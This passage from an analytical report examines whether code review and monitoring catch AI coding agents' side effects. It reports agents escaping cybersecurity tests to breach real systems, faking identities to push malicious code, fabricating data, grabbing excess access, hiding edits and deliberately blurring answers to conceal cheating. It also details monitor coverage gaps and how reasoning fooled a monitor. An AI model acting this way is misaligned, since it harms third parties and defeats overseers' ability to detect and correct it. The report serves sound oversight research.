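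A more basic difficulty is that, under automatic approval, a command has usually run by the time anyone reads it. Suppose a user watches half of the session and recognizes half of the dangerous commands that appear. To match the testers' 13.6 percent catch rate, the user would have to prevent the harm in 54 percent of the cases they recognize. That is plausible for a deletion that takes several minutes or an intrusion with many steps, but not for copying a password, which takes a fraction of a second.

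The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, where customers build their own agents, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

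In the same data, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a user who notices a problem late can often still undo it. But at that rate, a job with 100 actions would include nearly one irreversible action on average, and users can only undo the problems they notice.

### What users notice in the sessions

Researchers outside Anthropic have collected full session logs from developers who publish them, and these logs show what users object to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. In about 46 percent of turns, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

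With so much correction, many users are clearly paying attention, but this doesn't seem to protect them from insecure code. Users pushed back about equally often whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code. Yet when it did, the changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, as counted by an automatic scanner, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may also have differed in other ways.

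Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 percent of these episodes, misreported its own work in 23 percent and gone beyond the request in 10 percent. An episode could belong to more than one category. Ordinary users objected to these forms of misbehavior thousands of times without any safety program telling them to, which is good evidence that checking an agent's work also catches some misconduct.

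About 90 percent of the episodes did no harm beyond wasted effort or lost trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that agents are safe, because developers may be stopping problems before they spread. They also doubt that developers can keep up such constant review as agents take on longer jobs. The method counts an episode only if the developer objected to something. A copied password that nobody noticed would not be among the 16,118 episodes, so the study can't show what share of side effects users catch.

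Agents can also stop to ask the user for something. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code stopped by itself, 12 percent of the time it was to request missing credentials or access, which is what the agent with the billing bug should have done. The company also found that Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite among their open-source developers, with Claude asking in only about 3 percent of turns. This kind of oversight depends on the agent's own judgment, so it doesn't catch an agent that takes a password without asking.

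### Users as the safety mechanism

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report from the research institute Data & Society, dispute that users are in a position to intervene. They argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. For example, they cite OpenAI's announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company assured users that they were always in control because they could interrupt at any time. They object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

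They list four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention, which depends on the other three. They think agent developers concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. In one of their examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user checking how the agents reached the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

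The researchers did their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its answer fell within the permitted error, so someone who checked only the answer would have accepted it. When the researchers read how the agent had worked, they found that it had used the speed of a single fly, which happened to be close to the group average.

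The case shows that people can find hidden misconduct when they have the action record, the expertise and the time. But these researchers' job was to evaluate agents, and a customer who bought the same analysis would have had less reason to look for it. Passi and Singh studied a single laboratory in depth and did not measure how often oversight fails, so their report is mainly evidence of how it fails.

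Anthropic partly agrees with Passi and Singh. It wrote in February that oversight takes more than a person in the approval chain, and it urged developers to show users what agents are doing and give them simple ways to intervene. Both would therefore reject a rule that a person must approve every action. They differ on how much to infer from current behavior. Anthropic sees signs of active monitoring in the rising interruption rate, while Passi and Singh expect users to take the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

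On present evidence, Passi and Singh have the stronger case about side effects. Being ready to intervene is better than approving each step only if the user can see the harmful action, recognize it and stop or reverse it in time, and the logs contain no evidence that users can do any of this. Passi and Singh would make employers responsible for part of the solution. An organization that uses agents should decide in advance who may stop one, revoke its passwords and inspect its records, and should give those people paid time to do it, so that safety oversight has its own budget and isn't just an expected by-product of reviewing the work.

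## Incidents and how they were discovered

Usage logs mostly show problems that a user objected to. Incident reports also cover harm that users missed, and the better ones explain how somebody found it. The cases below date from 2025 and 2026. The relevant facts in each case are what the agent was asked to do, what it did beyond that, whether the deliverable would have shown this, and whether anyone found out in time.

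### A deleted database

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to write software. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive about the agent on the eighth day of the project and discovered the deletion on the ninth. The agent's code would not have shown the deletion, but the database was his own, so he was likely to notice the loss quickly, though not in time to prevent the damage.

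OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error, which could have delayed the discovery. Lemkin did complain about fake data, but the claim that the agent created it to hide the error comes from a summary that the OECD marks as AI-generated.

### A pull request that people refused

In July 2026, ordinary code review stopped an AI agent from getting malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a security exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude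 Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation, opened a pull request to add the malicious code, and invented several people to vouch for it.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the pull request and posted a warning. Two other users then argued in detail that he was wrong, according to Carrier Management (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with him. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent used a separate fake account to discredit him and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Demir, who assumed he was arguing with a human hacker, held his ground, and the project's maintainer rejected the change.

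This review met all four conditions for safety oversight. The harmful code was in the pull request, Demir recognized it, the project had good reason to reject it, and nobody had merged it yet. But AISI, which had set the task, did not review the pull request. The deliverable it wanted was a solution to the exercise, which didn't have to mention the pull request. AISI found out separately, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then read the agent's action record, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

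Nobody was paying Demir either, so the case shows that people can catch a harmful pull request, but not how often a paid reviewer would. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, including messages to real people that contained harmful files. No code reviewer would have seen those messages. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

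### Actions that a classifier blocked

A check on single actions can prevent harm that a review of the deliverable would find too late. Anthropic gives three examples of actions that its auto mode classifier blocked inside the company:

- Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
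- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

The user would probably have noticed the public report when they received a link to it, but strangers could have read it by then. Anyone who checked what the role allowed would have seen the excessive access, but a quick test would have missed it because an administrator can also read billing data. The lost training jobs would probably not have appeared in the session's output, but the people running them would soon have noticed.

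These examples show that the timing of a check can matter as much as how carefully someone does it. Anthropic picked them for a product announcement, so they don't show how often the classifier works.

Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations, which usually change a database's structure, on a production database.

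The uploaded token, like the copied billing password, would not have appeared in a pull request. The deleted branches are less clear. If the user had asked for a tidier repository, the shorter list of branches was the deliverable, but a reviewer would have to remember which branches used to be there to notice what was missing. Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered any of the three incidents or how much damage they did.

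Anthropic employees caught some dangerous actions themselves, according to the company's article. To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were refusals. The classifier missed 17 percent of the 52 actions, or about nine.

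In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Having customers review their own agents' work helps here because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant by it. A reviewer who didn't write the instructions could easily make the same mistake when reading the action record later.

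### Break-ins found months later

The most serious cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which developers tell agents to attack a simulated target. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within a day, a search of 141,006 runs had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. In its September alignment assessment, Anthropic added a fourth, which the first search had missed.

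All four began with the same kind of task. The model had to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag, from a target machine. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models then went beyond the exercise in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
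- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it realized the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task.

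The deliverable in a capture-the-flag exercise is the flag, and checking whether a model returned the right one doesn't show which other systems it entered on the way. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations involved in the first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity. The Python repository's security system removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but this didn't lead anyone to the AI agent behind it.

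Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its action records, and it did so only because another company's disclosure prompted it to. The earliest of the first three it found dated from April, about three months before the search. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the partner who built the exercises could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

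In a later, wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four. People could not have done this by hand, since reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

Software that reads action records can also reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A human reviewer who relies on an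 agent's own explanation could be misled in the same way.

Anthropic also judged the incidents too generously at first. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly continued its attack unless that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the models' behavior reckless and their reasoning biased towards finishing the task. So even a reviewer who finds the right record may need further tests to judge it.

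### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI took several weeks to grasp what its agents were doing, although some staff had seen early signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a difficult set of cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. They found ways to do both, and used an internal software service as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their tasks.

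The damage was extensive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's blog post and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
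|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and finds unauthorized internet access |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
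| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and allowed the tests to resume. An observer had seen the conduct in time, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A code reviewer who mentions something odd only in a comment could fail in the same way.

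Checking the answers would probably not have helped. Most of the agents that had obtained internet access had already got the correct flag by cheating, and OpenAI's grader did not check how they got it. However, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A sudden run of correct answers to them should have made an alert reviewer suspicious. Many agents continued the attack for days after finding their flags, though, so the answers might have arrived after the break-in.

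None of these cybersecurity tests was ordinary paid work. The agents had instructions to attack something, and the developers had removed some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's coding agent would break into another company. Anthropic considers its models' conduct in the tests unlikely in ordinary use. The tests are better evidence about discovery, because companies with expert security teams and complete records of the agents' actions still took weeks or months to find the problem.

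### What the deliverables would have shown

The table compares eight of these cases, leaving out those that add little to the comparison.

| Case | Visible in the deliverable? | What led to its discovery | In time to prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deleted | No | The customer noticed | No, but he recovered the data |
| Malicious pull request during AISI's test | Yes to the project, no to AISI | A passer-by read it, and AISI had a separate network alert | Yes |
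| Report nearly published | Probably, through its link | Classifier | Yes |
| Training jobs nearly stopped | Probably not | Classifier | Yes |
| Excessive cloud access | Yes, if someone checked the role | Classifier | Yes |
| Access token uploaded | No | Anthropic doesn't say | Unknown |
| Malicious Python package | No | A later search of action records | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | No, apart from suspicious answers | Hugging Face disclosed it first, then OpenAI had a security alert | No |

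In three of the eight cases, a reviewer had a fair chance of seeing the problem in a deliverable. A volunteer found one of these problems while reading the deliverable, the AISI pull request. In the other two cases, the classifier acted before anyone could review the work. Paid reviewers didn't discover any of the eight problems, but eight selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often they would.

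The cases give some support to the argument for overlap, because many agents overstepped when they were stuck, as on the unsolved ExploitGym tasks. AISI found that in some runs the instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Agents also make more errors on hard tasks, which gives customers the most reason to pay for review there. Commercial review may therefore cover the jobs where agents tend to overstep, though it usually examines the wrong evidence.

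But agents can also get stuck on easy tasks. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when an outage or bug blocked its work. The agent with the billing bug got stuck this way on an easy fix. A customer who reviews only difficult jobs would miss cases like that.

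### METR's collection of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a larger collection, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, and adds new cases as it finds them.

METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond what the user intended, so an agent that deleted the wrong branches by mistake might not qualify, even though the deletion was unauthorized. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight somebody would have needed to catch or stop the agent.

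Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. It therefore concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies use it.

Careful review might not have caught the other 39, or nearly nine in ten, because a side effect can go unnoticed even when the agent deceives no one. Even if the agent that uploaded the GitHub token hid nothing, a reviewer of its code would have found nothing wrong. METR found that the logs preserved the evidence, which supports examining action records more than it supports reading deliverables more closely.

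The Mythos Preview system card shows how an agent can hide misconduct even from a careful reader of its work. In one case, an early version of the model found a way to edit files without permission, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. In another, it obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate, which would have made the cheating harder to suspect. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version of the model.

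The five cases in 44 are not a rate for agents in general, because of how METR found its incidents:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

After finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, METR chose the 18 incidents from its own evaluations because they were especially interesting. Almost half of the collection comes from Anthropic, including 13 incidents involving Mythos Preview. This may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Many public cases are hard to grade because their descriptions are brief.

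### Cases that nobody publishes

Published incidents are a biased sample, most obviously because they leave out incidents that nobody discovered. If Anthropic had stopped after its July search, its January incident would still be missing from the sample. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. The companies in its risk assessment could redact non-public information about themselves and, before approving its use, could withdraw without public notice.

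Harm to a paying customer is also more likely to become public than harm to an outsider. Lemkin knew what he had lost and which company's agent was responsible. The organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed, so those cases became public only because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed them.

The bias against successful review may be just as large. GitHub warns reviewers of agent pull requests that some agents remove tests or weaken automatic checks to get their code to pass, and advises them to block such a change until somebody justifies it. A reviewer who follows this advice stops misbehavior, but the only trace may be one comment on a rejected pull request, and nobody is likely to write an incident report.

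An invented example shows how misleading the published record could be. Suppose that agents commit 1,000 harmful or unauthorized acts:

| How people find them | Acts found | Share published | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| The customer suffers a loss | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| A search of action records | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Nobody finds them | 550 | 0% | 0 |

Ordinary review found two thirds of all the acts that anyone discovered, but it accounts for only 3 of the 43 published cases, or 7 percent. The small number of review catches in published incidents is therefore weak evidence that reviewers catch little. Tang and colleagues also found thousands of objections in coding sessions, which suggests that people stop a lot of minor misbehavior without reporting it.

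This bias matters much less for conduct such as the token upload, which left nothing in the deliverable for a reviewer to catch.

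## How AI companies and outside evaluators rate code review as a safeguard

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own coding agents, and some publish assessments of what those agents could do wrong inside the company. How much these companies rely on ordinary code review for safety is informative because they know about incidents that never become public and can read complete records of the agents' actions.

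The question is a practical one at Anthropic because Claude now writes most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. If they still spent the same number of hours on review, each line would get an eighth of the time. Anthropic's August risk report describes Claude's share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

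### How Anthropic reviews Claude's code

The share is roughly 90 percent for Claude Code's own code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team reviews that code and includes the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which only automated reviewers could do.

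According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic combines several layers of automated checks with AI reviewers and asks for human approval of some changes, depending on the risk. It aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more regressions (working features that break) or production incidents.

Those are mainly commercial measures. They partly cover safety, since a production incident could be a security breach, but a password that an agent copied and nobody has yet misused would count as neither. The team could therefore cut human review, see no change in either number, and still not know whether its agents had begun to overreach more often. Using a risk rating to decide which changes need human review has a similar weakness if the rating depends only on the changed code, because it can't reflect anything the agent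 did elsewhere.

### Where review fits in Anthropic's risk argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

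Anthropic lists pull request review as one of four kinds of "blocking interventions". The others are security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), isolated environments for training and testing, and isolation plus blocking classifiers for agents working inside the company. The label fits because a reviewer can reject a change before it takes effect. Anthropic had called the same safeguard "pull-request monitoring" in its February report.

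The August passage on pull request review takes up less than a page, while the description of monitoring after the event takes about six. Length is only a rough guide to importance, and weight security gets equally little space, but the report's main argument about stopping harm inside the company also depends on monitoring. For reversible harm, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would detect at least one, and the company would then limit the damage.

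Repeated attempts can make a mediocre check look very strong. Suppose that monitors cover 80 percent of activity and recognize 70 percent of the harmful attempts they read. They catch a single attempt 56 percent of the time. If the model makes five attempts and each has an independent chance of being caught, the monitors catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.7)^5 = 98 percent

But if all five attempts happen in the same place, they are either all monitored or all unmonitored, and the probability of catching at least one is only 0.8 × (1 − 0.3^5), or about 80 percent. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. It thought its models were unlikely to exploit the gaps, so it treated them as a fixed reduction in the detection rate.

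Code review doesn't cover actions that leave no trace in a diff. If an agent copied passwords a hundred times, a reviewer who reads only diffs would be no more likely to notice the hundredth copy than the first. The report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and reviewers have a good chance of seeing only some of them. The right-hand column below is an inference from what pull requests show, not Anthropic's own rating.

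| Route to catastrophe | Could it show in Anthropic's pull requests? |
|---|---|
| Weaker effort across much safety research | Partly, but it would look like mediocre work |
| Sabotage of particular safety research | Yes, if the sabotage is in the experiment's code |
| Hidden weaknesses in code that help later models | Yes |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Only if someone reviews the data as well |
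| A model copying itself out of the company | Probably not |
| Unauthorized agents running inside the company | Probably not |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | No |
| Interference with government decisions | No |

Anthropic considers it likely that all its safeguards together would mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally.

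Review can also support a risk argument indirectly, as evidence of how often sabotage happens. An earlier Anthropic pilot report on sabotage risk used manual and automated checks on each pull request partly for this purpose. If reviewers would catch 60 percent of sabotaged changes and have never found one, there have probably been few, because the chance of missing even three in a row is only about 6 percent. If they would catch only 10 percent, they would have about a 5 percent chance of missing 28 in a row. For conduct that never appears in a diff, the catch rate is close to zero, so a clean review record is almost no evidence.

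### What the companies' monitors read

Because pull requests leave out so much, separate monitoring of agent activity has to cover the rest. Anthropic's main system is asynchronous, so it checks activity afterwards and doesn't hold up the agent. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads single responses, including the agent's reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which gives it more of the context needed to judge whether the user authorized an action.

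| Monitor | Most common agent software | Other traffic with signs of tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Response only | All responses with extended reasoning | 5% of responses with extended reasoning |
| Prompt and response | 25% of those containing actions | 0.2% |

These figures apply to most but not all internal users. The second monitor also reviews everything the first one flags, plus another 0.02 percent of all traffic.

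Sampling 25 percent of prompts covers more than 25 percent of an agent's actions, because each prompt normally includes what happened earlier in the session. If the agent in the billing job copied the password and then took nine more actions, the chance of sampling at least one of the ten prompts that include the copy is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 percent. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the chance is only 2 percent. The system's coverage of side effects therefore depends heavily on which software the employee used to run the agent.

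The monitors can also miss dangerous behavior in the text they review. The response-only monitor flagged 96 percent of the stealthy conversations Anthropic selected from SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a hidden harmful goal. It flagged 72 percent of single responses that Anthropic had written to resemble the reasoning of a misaligned model. The monitor that also reads prompts did well on artificial examples of dangerous behavior, and its newer version flagged all of them. But the monitor flagged only five of seven real internal transcripts that Anthropic had chosen for recklessness or security risk. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, though they resemble the copied password case more than the artificial examples do.

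In another exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after people had used it in several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which tests a model's behavior in many artificial situations, missed the problem, but monitoring of the model's activity detected it. So reading an agent's activity can help even when the harm is in the code, where a reviewer could also find it. This model was easier to catch than a determined saboteur would be, because Anthropic hadn't trained it to hide what it was doing.

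### How much people read, and how soon

People see very little of this activity. After the monitors flag something, software filters out common false alarms and summarizes the rest. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 agent runs a week. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* gives a figure of roughly 30 summaries. Even if each run took 20 minutes to read, reviewing 50 would take less than 17 hours a week, under half of a full-time job.

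The filtering is unavoidable because real misbehavior is so rare. The response-only monitor flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary internal traffic. If one response in 100,000 were seriously misaligned and the monitor caught 72 percent of these, it would raise about 1,700 flags for each real case it caught. People reading those flags unfiltered would face the same low-prevalence problem as a code reviewer looking for leaked passwords.

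OpenAI reports that it monitors about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic with a frontier reasoning model, which finishes its review about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security. However, METR estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from agents inside OpenAI that ran on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the first is for coding traffic and the second is for all agent traffic from the stronger models. METR also found other gaps, which OpenAI says it has patched.

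Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its offline monitoring since April to most other forms of internal agent use with frontier models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Even with wider coverage, a warning that arrives after 30 minutes can come too late for the person deciding whether to merge. In public repositories, half of agents' ordinary pull requests closed within about seven minutes, though the companies' own changes may take longer. Neither the monitor nor the reviewer can stop an agent from copying a password. Preventing that would require a check on the action itself.

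### Does a second system show that review is weak?

Any organization that could suffer a very large loss has reason to buy several layers of protection, even when the first one is good. The fact that the companies pay for monitoring as well as code review therefore doesn't show that they distrust code review.

Suppose a serious act of sabotage has probability q per year and would cost L. Review stops a share d1 of such acts, and monitoring would stop a share d2 of the rest at a cost of c. Monitoring is worth buying when

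q · L · (1 − d1) · d2 > c

With invented values of 1 percent for q, $10 billion for L and one half for d2, monitoring saves $45 million a year if review stops 10 percent of sabotage and $500,000 a year if review stops 99 percent. A company would buy a $400,000 monitoring system in either case, so the purchase doesn't show how well review works.

The companies also have other reasons to monitor. Much of what agents do, such as running experiments, never produces a pull request. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess and report on catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic also uses monitoring data from internal work to judge how well aligned its models are, since real work is not a test that a model could detect.

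Anthropic already has AI reviewers to catch bad code that people overlook, but it also runs monitors that read agents' prompts, reasoning and actions. What the monitors read is better evidence of how Anthropic rates code review than the fact that they exist. If companies worried only about people overlooking bad code, they could add more code reviewers. Monitoring prompts, reasoning and actions suggests that Anthropic doesn't think the finished code adequately shows what an agent did, even if it thinks its reviewers read code very well.

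### What a stronger claim for review would require

A company can make code review a serious safety measure, but it would have to test it as one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes what a fictional robot company would need to show. The company mainly has to show that review prevents or detects harmful code before it is merged, with a stated minimum effectiveness against a stated adversary. The adversary writes code as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over any number of pull requests.

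To test this, the company would plant attacks spread over two to five pull requests. It would measure how many its reviewers caught, how many harmless changes they wrongly flagged, and how many further pull requests went by before anyone noticed an attack. Catching such an attack is much harder than finding one SQL injection in 140 lines, because each piece may be harmless by itself.

The proposal also requires two people to review every change that matters for safety, and the reviewing engineer can't be the one who prompted the agent. The reviewer first reads the code without the agent's explanation. Software blocks any code that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement or a change ticket. That rule would catch some overreach inside the codebase, but an agent could still copy a password while working on an approved ticket.

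The other rules respond to weaknesses that Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) identify in a generic AI company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they reconstruct the company's safeguards from public documents and analyze them with methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Reviewers who read the agent's account first tend to accept its stated intention, which makes their judgment less independent. They also judge changes one at a time, so small permission exceptions can each seem sensible but together give an agent far too much access.

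Over several months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the agents' code and tests. If the agents share a blind spot, the tests they write can miss the resulting errors. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish summary indicators of whether such controls still work and give the detailed data to a designated auditor. Their analysis identifies ways oversight could fail but can't establish how often it does, and real companies may have safeguards they don't disclose.

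### METR's judgments

METR has seen more of this non-public information than most outsiders. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used and monitored agents internally in February and March 2026. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have made one very robust and, in particular, could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

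METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behavior, although its quality varied. It also found that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which gives a monitor something useful to read. Neither finding is much evidence about reviewers who see only the code.

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A company can't have that evidence when it first gives a new model to its own staff.

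By October, METR was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

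METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any of its conclusions during that process. The criticism is therefore credible, though METR did not test the safeguards again for the review.

If METR is right, the low risk rating is poor evidence that code review works. A company whose reviewers missed nearly everything could earn the same rating if its models weren't capable of much sabotage. METR's spring assessment found that agents were noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. An agent needs those skills to get a hidden attack past a company that is looking for it, but not for simpler failures such as copying a password into the wrong folder.

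## What happens to review when agents become reliable at the tasks customers buy

Agents are failing less often every few months. If that continues, they will eventually become reliable enough at each kind of job that review is no longer worth paying for. The time-horizon curve gives a rough estimate of when this will happen.

### A projection of when paid review lapses

At the curve's average slope of 0.6, an agent succeeds on 90 percent of jobs that would take a human expert eight hours once its 50 percent horizon reaches about 100 hours, and on 99 percent once it reaches about 1,600 hours. Reaching those horizons from 16 hours takes 2.7 and 6.7 doublings. In the break-even model, a customer stops paying $60 for a review at 90 percent success if a defect costs $1,000, and at 99 percent if a defect costs $10,000.

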